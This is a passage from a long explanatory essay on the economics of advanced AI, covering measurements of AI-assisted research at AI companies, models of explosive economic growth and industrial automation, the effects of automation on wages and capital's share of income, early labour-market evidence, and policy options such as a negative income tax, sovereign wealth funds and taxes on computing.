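The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of one between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do, which rules out severe bottlenecks. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker becomes less useful as human work becomes scarce, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth can still occur if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but nobody knows how fast it will. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to show explosive growth. The six-year simulation leaves out these bottlenecks,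 and a real loop would run into Ord's minimum generation time before it reached a singularity.

### Measurements at the AI companies

The Decoder reports that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but writing code is only part of AI research. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time, doing it instantly would make them just twice as fast.

Anthropic's own assessment is lower still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

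AI is also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But researchers are more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so Claude might do less well against them on ordinary decisions.

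AI can also work alone for longer. According to METR measurements cited by The Next Web, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Ord cautions against reading too much into this measure, because even an infinite score would only mean that AI could do the kinds of task in METR's test without error. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

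Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, describes recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal, in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), reports that the company released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement runs on its own. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can publish more versions of a model without improving it any faster.

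AI can also do a growing share of the work without the loop accelerating. If research gets harder at about the same rate as AI adds effort, progress stays steady, as in the middle column of the table. Outsiders could better judge whether the loop is accelerating if companies published how long each round of improvement takes, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes also measuring how well improvements carry over to the next system and how quickly further progress gets harder.

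### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years even without a software loop. By a century of progress, they mean what researchers would achieve in 100 years if research effort kept growing by about 4% a year. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on estimates for the American economy, and work out how much research effort it would take to go ten times faster:

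1. To make knowledge grow ten times faster at once, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas become harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, this multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.

Multiplying the two gives about 620, so effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold over the decade, close to doubling every year.

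Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers together, which they think is likely within two decades. By then, training runs have stopped getting bigger. Each year, the computing available to run AI doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold in a decade. By their formula, that amounts to more than 300 years of progress.

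The assumed gain from algorithms is generous, because elsewhere in the paper MacAskill and Moorhouse tie such gains to growth in training runs, which has ended in this scenario. But the conclusion would hold even if algorithms stopped improving, since ten yearly doublings of computing power would still multiply research effort by 1,024, just above the requirement.

Physical experiments are a more serious problem, because in the formula, thinking can freely replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that their claim is about average progress, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. That makes the claim easier to satisfy but less impressive, since a decade could count as a century of progress even if new drugs took as long as ever to reach patients.

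A footnote in the paper weakens the claim further. It uses a formula in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Multiplying effort by ten million then makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, while fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about 15%. The margin is narrow, and the formula leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this included, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit.

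## Whether output would grow explosively

AI could speed up economic growth even if it never discovered anything, because machines that can do people's jobs add to the workforce, and factories can build more of these machines.

World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. Explosive growth is around ten times faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets the threshold at output more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a disaster does not count. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast for long.

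### Why replacing workers could speed up growth

Companies can build more machines, but the number of workers depends on births and migration. This limits growth, just as a bakery that buys a second oven but can't find a second baker won't sell twice as much bread. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that rich countries have therefore relied on making each worker more productive, which has given them growth of about 2% a year. If AI and robots could do workers' jobs, companies could also expand the workforce by investing in more AI and robots.

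Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses a simple formula for a fully automated economy that isn't short of land or materials:

growth rate = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, q is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, 5% of machines wear out each year, and people reinvest 20% of output, roughly as they do now. The economy then grows by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5% a year. For growth to reach 30%, people would have to reinvest 70% of output, or each dollar's worth of machines would have to produce three and a half times as much. So full automation does not make growth explosive by itself, though it does give investors a reason to keep building, since extra machines no longer stand idle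 for lack of workers.

Research adds a second source of growth. Suppose a fully automated economy doubles both its machines and its research effort. Twice as many machines produce twice as much. On the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, doubling research effort eventually raises knowledge by about 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold in total. Because output grows by more than inputs, there is proportionally more to reinvest in the next round, and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates if doubling the machines raises output by only about 60%.

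A similar feedback may have sped up growth before. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* bases its case partly on this record. It argues that because growth has sped up greatly over the long run, 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. But estimates of output in the distant past are unreliable, and economists dispute how well the feedback explains them.

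### Robots that build robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. A steelworks, for example, buys ore, coal and electricity, and the mines and power stations buy steel. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, includes the cost of making them, and calculates how fast the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. With the production methods of 2017, physical output would double about once a year.

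The doubling time depends on how long equipment takes to produce its own replacement. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock earns back its price in six weeks. But the robot also needs factories, machine tools and electricity, which take much longer to pay for themselves. With current technology, energy production limits the doubling time most, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*.

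Construction adds to the delay, because a half-built factory produces nothing. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla put up its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. Allowing for such delays, the economy still doubles in well under two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if companies redesign production around cheap robot labour.

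Reaching this pace would take several years. Today's economy makes few robots, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. People would also want to consume some of the output. If they consumed half, the doubling time would be 20 months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simpler calculation. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, their number doubles about every two and a half years. Even at this slower rate, the number of factories grows by just over 30% a year.

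These calculations assume AI that can do all the work people do. Binder argues that robots mainly lack good control, since people already perform surgery and build underwater structures with remote-controlled machines. These examples are good evidence that better control would let robots do some jobs, but weaker evidence that cheap machines could do every job on a building site.

Chips may also limit growth more than the tables suggest. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that the most advanced chip production is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. Even if chips are a small share of spending, a shortage could hold back growth because the economy can't do without them. The tables also cover whole industries, so they can't show a shortage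 of one specialised machine.

### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

The case against explosive growth starts from tasks that machines cannot do. Take an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, whose outputs are X and Z. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, total output is:

Y = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ X + ½ ÷ Z)

X and Z both start at one, so Y does too. If AI makes X unlimited while Z stays the same, the term ½ ÷ X falls to zero and Y only doubles. With an elasticity of one, the formula is Y = √(X × Z), and output grows without limit as X does.

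| Output of the automated group (X) | Total output, elasticity ½ | Automated group's share of spending, elasticity ½ | Total output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | Unlimited |

Spending moves away from the automated tasks because they become cheap. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why work that improves slowly becomes relatively expensive. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1800, but their pay has to keep up with other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As slowly improving work takes up a growing share of spending, growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate at which that work improves.

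Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 chapter, showing that an economy could automate almost everything and still grow at a limited rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

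How far AI could raise output depends on how much of the economy it takes over. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2%, since software is about 2% of the economy. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half. Unlimited output from cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise total output by 50% at the same elasticity, and by less than a fifth at 0.3, the value they prefer.

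These examples hold the rest of the economy fixed, so they understate the ceiling on output. In the two-group example, AI frees half of the workers. If they could all do the remaining tasks equally well, Z would double and total output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Binder makes a similar point about an economy where people still have to do one task in 20. The workers freed from the other 19 could do that one, so production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. The need for retraining would make the actual gain smaller, since a displaced accountant, for example, may not be good at nursing.

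Output could also grow explosively before reaching a ceiling. If it quadrupled in five years and then levelled off, it would have grown by 32% a year over that period. The possibility of such a temporary surge is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three main arguments for explosive growth. Bottlenecks prevent the surge only if they keep the ceiling low or make automation slow.

### Why the forecasts differ

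In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity by multiplying the share of work it could affect by how much it would save on that work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the method. For example, if AI profitably does 5% of the economy's work and makes it 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75% in total. Jones and Tonetti put Acemoglu's result at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his evidence and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both forecasts covered about a decade, but Acemoglu assumed AI would stay roughly as it was in 2023, so his forecast is little help in predicting the effects of far more capable systems.

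In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation continues over time. If machines improve at the pace of recent American history, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's critique, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that a later version has growth reaching 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come much sooner.

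The slow forecast depends on an uncertain estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI makes American GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is one reason it stops at 2030.

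Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that people can run online with their own assumptions. Investment buys effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives GATE's standard elasticity of substitution between tasks as 0.61. At that value, unlimited output from half of the tasks could only triple total output if nothing else changed. Growth can still become explosive in such a model if AI goes on to automate the other half. But GATE does not distinguish physical tasks from mental ones, and it leaves out possible shortages of training data. It also assumes that a single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit, which real companies would not do.

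| Forecast | Work that machines do | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A small share, with roughly the AI of 2023 | Under 0.1 percentage points extra a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | A growing share, at the historical pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | A growing share, at the pace of computing | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year in 2030 |
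| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all work | Over 30% a year, with about even odds this century |
| Binder | All work | Physical output doubles about once a year |

The most important difference is in the middle column. Binder's tables give the fastest growth even though they assume that industries need their inputs in fixed proportions, which is the most severe kind of bottleneck. Growth can still be that fast because machines can supply every input. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once machines take over the last essential tasks. The elasticity matters a great deal while people still have to do some of the work, and much less afterwards.

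Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a firm conclusion from Jones's argument, but Jones also considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. The bottleneck argument is stronger for the next few years, since robots still can't do most physical jobs. Anyone forecasting slow growth over several decades would have to explain why robots will never do those jobs, or why people won't let them.

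### Energy, materials and the environment

An economy that doubled every year would soon need enormous amounts of energy. Binder expects it to use up cheap oil after growing severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. At today's costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

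Metals would become more expensive as miners turned to poorer deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that raising world energy use 100-fold with solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits. Ordinary rock contains far more copper, and aluminium can replace it in many uses. Binder finds that even much higher metal costs would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output.

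Land and other natural resources are harder to replace, but they currently earn less than 5% of income. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, they earn exactly 5% and technology improves by 1% a year. Fully automating labour then raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs. If resources were harder to substitute, their fixed supply would eventually stop growth from accelerating, though perhaps only after the economy had become many times larger.

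Heat could limit growth even without fossil fuels. If people used 100 times as much energy as now and it came from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.

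O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expect explosive growth to be catastrophic for the environment. They doubt that greater efficiency would solve the problem, because when a factory needs less energy for each product, its owner often makes more products (the rebound effect). They favour caps on total resource use, which would prevent a rebound in whatever the caps cover. Caps could still allow growth in goods and services that use few resources. But governments would have to enforce the caps while rivals without them grew faster.

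### Regulation and demand

Governments could slow an industrial explosion by refusing permits for mines, factories and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that stopping it would require lasting worldwide cooperation, because one country that allowed it could become much richer than the rest. That may overstate how eager countries would be to allow it. After the 1980s, most Western countries ordered hardly any nuclear reactors for decades, even though no treaty stopped them. But the gains from full automation would be far larger, so nuclear power is only a rough comparison.

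Growth also requires demand for the output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy doubling every year would meet that demand in under four years. After that, growth would have to come from new products, huge projects or arms races. Wars and rivalries could absorb almost unlimited production, but growth driven by them would be unwelcome.

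### What current figures can show

AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of their effect on growth. Sales of $100 billion a year equal only about 0.3% of American GDP. Customers may gain much more than they pay, or they may be paying for experiments that never save them money. Revenue also isn't a net addition to GDP, because when a bank, for example, buys AI services, statisticians count them as a cost of producing the bank's own services.

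Investment in data centres raises GDP as soon as construction begins, whether or not the computers turn out to be useful. An investment boom could therefore come before either explosive growth or a crash. Productivity figures are more informative, but statisticians publish them after a delay and then revise them. Measured productivity can also dip while companies reorganise around a new technology.

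AI has had fairly small effects on the American labour market so far, but in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. Physical production would be a better test of Binder's prediction. If robots were starting to replace labour throughout industry, the output of robots, machine tools and electricity should all accelerate, and each unit should take fewer people to produce. Fast growth in data centres alone would not show that robots were replacing labour in this way.

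### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, so it can miss large gains. If a tenant has a free chatbot write a letter to her landlord instead of paying a lawyer $200, she is better off, but GDP falls by $200. Korinek and colleagues leave most such gains out of their scenarios because GDP largely excludes household use of AI. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even when its benefits are immense.

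Cheap goods also add little to measured growth, because growth figures weight each product by how much people spend on it. In the two-group example, once the automated group's output has risen to 100, doubling it again raises total output by only 0.5%. If people spent nearly all their money on services that only humans provide, factories could double production every year while GDP grew by a few percent. Binder does not try to convert physical output into GDP, because automation would transform the prices used in the conversion. Low GDP growth would be a misleading sign of safety if factory output were growing rapidly, because a country could use the factories to make weapons.

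Explosive growth can also leave people no better off. In Binder's fastest case, the economy reinvests everything it makes, so nobody consumes any of the output. GDP counts a missile and a hospital as equal if they cost the same, and it does not subtract damage from pollution. Ruan adds that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. Growth would still let a country afford better food, housing and medicine, but whether its people get them depends on who receives the income.

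Even widely shared growth may bring smaller benefits as people get richer. O'Neill and colleagues argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that most Americans' reported happiness kept rising with income, but by roughly the same amount each time income doubled. If the higher income causes the greater happiness, going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 helps a person about as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000, even though the second increase is ten times as large.

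## What happens to wages and who owns the gains

Most people get their share of what an economy produces by working. In rich countries, pay makes up roughly 60% of national income, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital such as companies, machines and buildings. If machines could do nearly all the work, these owners might receive almost all the income, even if the country got richer every year.

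### Why pay can rise and then fall

Automation can both raise and lower pay. A bricklayer can lay more bricks a day once his employer buys a machine that mixes the mortar, so his work becomes more valuable. But the people who used to mix mortar need other jobs, and if many of them take up bricklaying, bricklayers' pay falls.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when each effect is stronger. They divide all work into very small tasks. Machines can do the simpler tasks, and only people can do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, output per worker is:

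Y = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ M + (1 − a)²)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do, and M is the number of machines per worker, each able to do as much as one person on those tasks. Pay per worker is Y² × (1 − a)². With ten machines per worker, the equations give:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
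| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the model, pay rises at first because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once machines can do about 70% of tasks, pay starts to fall because too many workers are competing for too few tasks. Beyond 91%, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and each worker earns only what a machine would cost for the same work.

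Adding machines raises pay as long as there are tasks only people can do. At 90% automation, pay would be 1.2 with ten machines per worker and about 30 with 100. But once machines can do every task, pay is 1 however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which eventually lowers pay, and investment in machines, which raises it.

### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

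Korinek and Suh measure a task's difficulty by how much computing a machine needs to do it. A human brain can do only a finite amount of computing, which suggests that the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit and that machines could eventually pass it. If there is no limit, some tasks will always need people.

Technology has always created new jobs, but Korinek and Suh treat these as new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what an AI system should produce, writes instructions, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did tasks like these before AI existed. New jobs don't protect workers if machines can do every task in them.

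They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rises by about 2% a year, like output |
| AGI within 20 years | Everything | Rises slightly, then collapses before full automation |
| AGI within five years | Everything | Collapses after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapses, then starts to recover around year nine |

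Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both AGI scenarios. The dates come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

An endless supply of human tasks does not guarantee rising pay either. With the settings in these simulations, long-run pay growth is highest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over 15% a year, pay grows by only 6%. If they take over more than 18%, pay collapses because companies can't build machines quickly enough to keep human work scarce. If resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, earn 10% of income, pay peaks after about ten years even under business as usual.

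These are averages. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group whom machines can't replace earns more and more, while most workers' pay drops sharply. They also find that slowing automation could raise pay, but the country would give up a growing part of its potential output.

### Pay and the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy in which computers could do all valuable work. Suppose a tax adviser earns $50 an hour, and AI can do an hour of her work with $20 of computing. Employers then have no reason to pay her more than $20. If the price of that computing falls to $2, she can earn at most $2 an hour from that work. If she can also settle disputes between business partners, and it costs $30 in computing for AI to do an hour of that work equally well, she could earn up to $30 an hour by switching.

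Her pay stays above zero in Restrepo's model because computing always has other uses. A chip that is preparing tax returns can't design a drug at the same time. Her two dollars might also buy more. If everything she buys became 25 times cheaper, she would be as well off as when she earned $50. Software might become that cheap, but a flat in central London probably wouldn't, because nobody can make more land there.

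The pay of a worker who earns $50 an hour could fall gradually or suddenly. If AI can already do her work but needs $80 of computing an hour, employers will keep paying her $50 until the computing costs less than that, and her pay will then fall with the cost. If computing is already cheap and only the right algorithm is missing, her pay could drop from $50 to $2 soon after somebody finds it.

Restrepo shows that total pay would nonetheless be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Any group of workers could leave the AI economy and produce things in the old way. A competitive economy already puts people where they add the most, so these workers must add at least as much by staying as they would by leaving.

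This is less reassuring than it sounds, because total pay can rise while many people's pay falls. The workers who left would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. He adds that the combined income of workers and resource owners would still rise, but that is little help to someone who owns no land. His comparison is also with an economy that has no computers at all. In the first table, pay under full automation is no lower than it was without machines, but it is nearly 80% below its peak. People today already benefit from working with machines, so their pay could fall a great deal without contradicting Restrepo's result.

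### A smaller share of a larger economy

The labour share can shrink to almost nothing while workers get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Later it produces 12,000, and workers receive 120. Their pay has doubled, although the labour share has fallen from 60% to 1%. Owners now receive 11,880, about 300 times as much as before.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing grows without limit, while pay for human work cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace it. This could take a long time. He cites estimates of at least 10^16 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. By those figures, eight billion brains did at least 80,000 times as much computing as the world's computers. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same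 job.

As labour's share of income falls, people's living standards depend more on what they own. Ownership is much less equal than pay. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households own.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would make this inequality grow without limit. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was mostly wrong about the past, because when capital grew faster than the workforce, the scarcity of labour raised wages and lowered returns. But if robots could build and operate other robots, owners could keep reinvesting without needing more workers.

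Differences in saving would then lead to very large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each have $100,000 that earns 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of the return and the other 20%. After 50 years, the first has about $4.7 million and the second about $270,000. Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because owners can move their capital abroad.

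Their argument faces several objections. Heirs often divide or waste fortunes, though AI might manage the money better than they would. Competition can pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices, but people need some income to benefit from them. High taxes on capital could discourage investment that would make everyone richer. Labour may also never become fully replaceable, because customers may still want people to provide some things.

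### Work that people want people to do

Computers have been better than the best chess players since the 1990s, but fans still watch people play. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep pay growing after full automation becomes possible.

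Restrepo expects less from such jobs. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists in the world. In his model, a preference for the human touch only raises the amount of computing needed to replace a person. People might still do much of the work in hotels, live performance and other fields, but their pay would be capped. This is convincing when customers care only about the result, but less so when they want a human to do the work, as in championship chess, because more computing can't make a machine human.

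In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek describes a human economy alongside a fast-growing machine economy. "Human touch" is the bottleneck in the human economy, so its price rises relative to the price of machine-made goods, as concert ticket prices did in Baumol's example.

The income this work could provide depends mostly on how much the economy grows. Suppose people spend 5% of their income on human work. If output grows to 20 times today's level, that 5% equals all of today's output, and total pay rises by two-thirds. If output only doubles, total pay falls by five-sixths.

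Workers also can't support themselves just by selling services to one another, because they need food and electricity from the owners of machines. To pay for these, they would have to sell services to the owners, but a few thousand billionaires can use only a limited number of concerts and other human services. The pay might also go mostly to stars, as in chess, where few of the millions of players make a living from tournaments.

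### Employment and pay so far

Studies of workers have found small average effects from AI, with some signs of harm to beginners. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Ruan notes that adoption was rapid but had little effect on earnings or hours in the first years. The study could rule out average changes of more than about 2%, but its comparison would miss effects on people whom employers never hired.

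*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses monthly payroll records for millions of American workers to study hiring. By mid-2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, with no similar decline among older workers in the same jobs. Pay hardly changed. The researchers adjusted for problems that affected whole companies, but other causes remain possible. For example, companies may have been cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic.

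Beginners also gain the most from some AI tools. When a company gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer-support agents in stages, they solved roughly 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved the most. The two findings are compatible, because a company whose beginners get more done may need fewer of them.

Studies of older forms of AI have found conflicting effects on employment. Ruan cites one that associates AI exposure in Europe with job growth, mostly in highly skilled occupations, and another that finds AI adoption reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States.

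None of these studies covers the AI agents of late 2026. Rising pay would be weak evidence that workers are safe, because in Korinek and Suh's model pay rises until automation is far advanced. It is also uncertain whether AI will affect wages or employment first. A model of competing firms by the economist Alex Imas and his colleagues suggests that wages will change first, but among young Americans employment has.

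### When falling pay does harm

Falling wages do serious harm if people lose their earnings before they gain a secure claim on what the machines produce. A retired couple with a good pension could live through a collapse in wages without losing income. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, wages eventually recover, but a worker who loses her income in year three and doesn't regain it until year nine still has to pay rent in between.

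Replacing lost pay is much easier if the economy has grown a lot. Suppose workers lose half of their income, an amount equal to 30% of today's output. Replacing it would take 3% of output if the economy had grown tenfold, but 25% if it had grown by only 20%. The most difficult case may therefore be AI that is good enough to replace many people but not good enough to make the country much richer.

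### Transfers, shared ownership and taxes

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, evaluates eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency (control over their own lives and their part in democracy), their feasibility, and whether they would last across different scenarios. These aims can conflict. A government can start paying people an income quickly, but they then depend on it. Ownership gives them more control but takes longer to build up.

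A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing, and less as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. This costs less than paying everyone $12,000, and total payments rise automatically when wages fall. A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures and recommends introducing them in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre. Its evaluation was automated, so it is weak evidence of how people and governments would behave.

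Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 American pilots over the past decade that gave people regular cash payments with no restrictions on spending. The pilots can show how families use the money while most other people still have jobs, but not how a country would pay for transfers after most wages had disappeared. Payroll taxes alone raise about a third of American federal revenue, so the government would lose income just as more people needed help.

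Shared ownership gives people a direct claim on profits. A government could build a public investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund) that pays dividends to citizens, or it could give each person shares. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, which shows that the security of a public fund depends on politics.

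Some people propose giving everyone a share of computing power, called universal basic compute. Epoch AI sets out the argument that cash payments are fragile, because governments may stop supporting citizens whose labour has become nearly worthless. People who controlled computers could keep some leverage, because they could switch them off. A fixed percentage of all computing would hold its value better than a fixed allowance, because the total keeps growing. If the price of the computing that replaces an hour of work falls from $20 to $2, an allowance of 1,000 such hours falls in value from $20,000 to $2,000.

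Taxes on capital or computing can pay for transfers or slow automation, but these purposes conflict. A $35 tax on the computing that does an hour of the tax adviser's work would raise its cost from $20 to $55. Her employer would then keep her, because she costs $50, and the government would collect no computing tax on her work. Once the computing costs $2, the tax has to exceed $48 to protect her job, and customers pay $50 for something that could cost them $2. A tax low enough that companies still automate would raise money. Taxes on land would discourage investment less than taxes on new machines, but they would miss most profits from AI.

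The best remedy depends on how many people lose work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours expanding unemployment insurance and helping the worst-affected industries if unemployment reaches 10%. For unprecedented unemployment, it suggests, with less confidence, new taxes and possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared equity. Anthropic would probably have to pay some of those taxes, so its support for them counts for more than its support for policies that cost it nothing. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse several long-term scenarios for the United States and conclude that policies that work across many of them would be especially valuable.

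In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They asked leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The signatories agree that large-scale job losses are possible, but the statement does not estimate how likely they are or choose between remedies.

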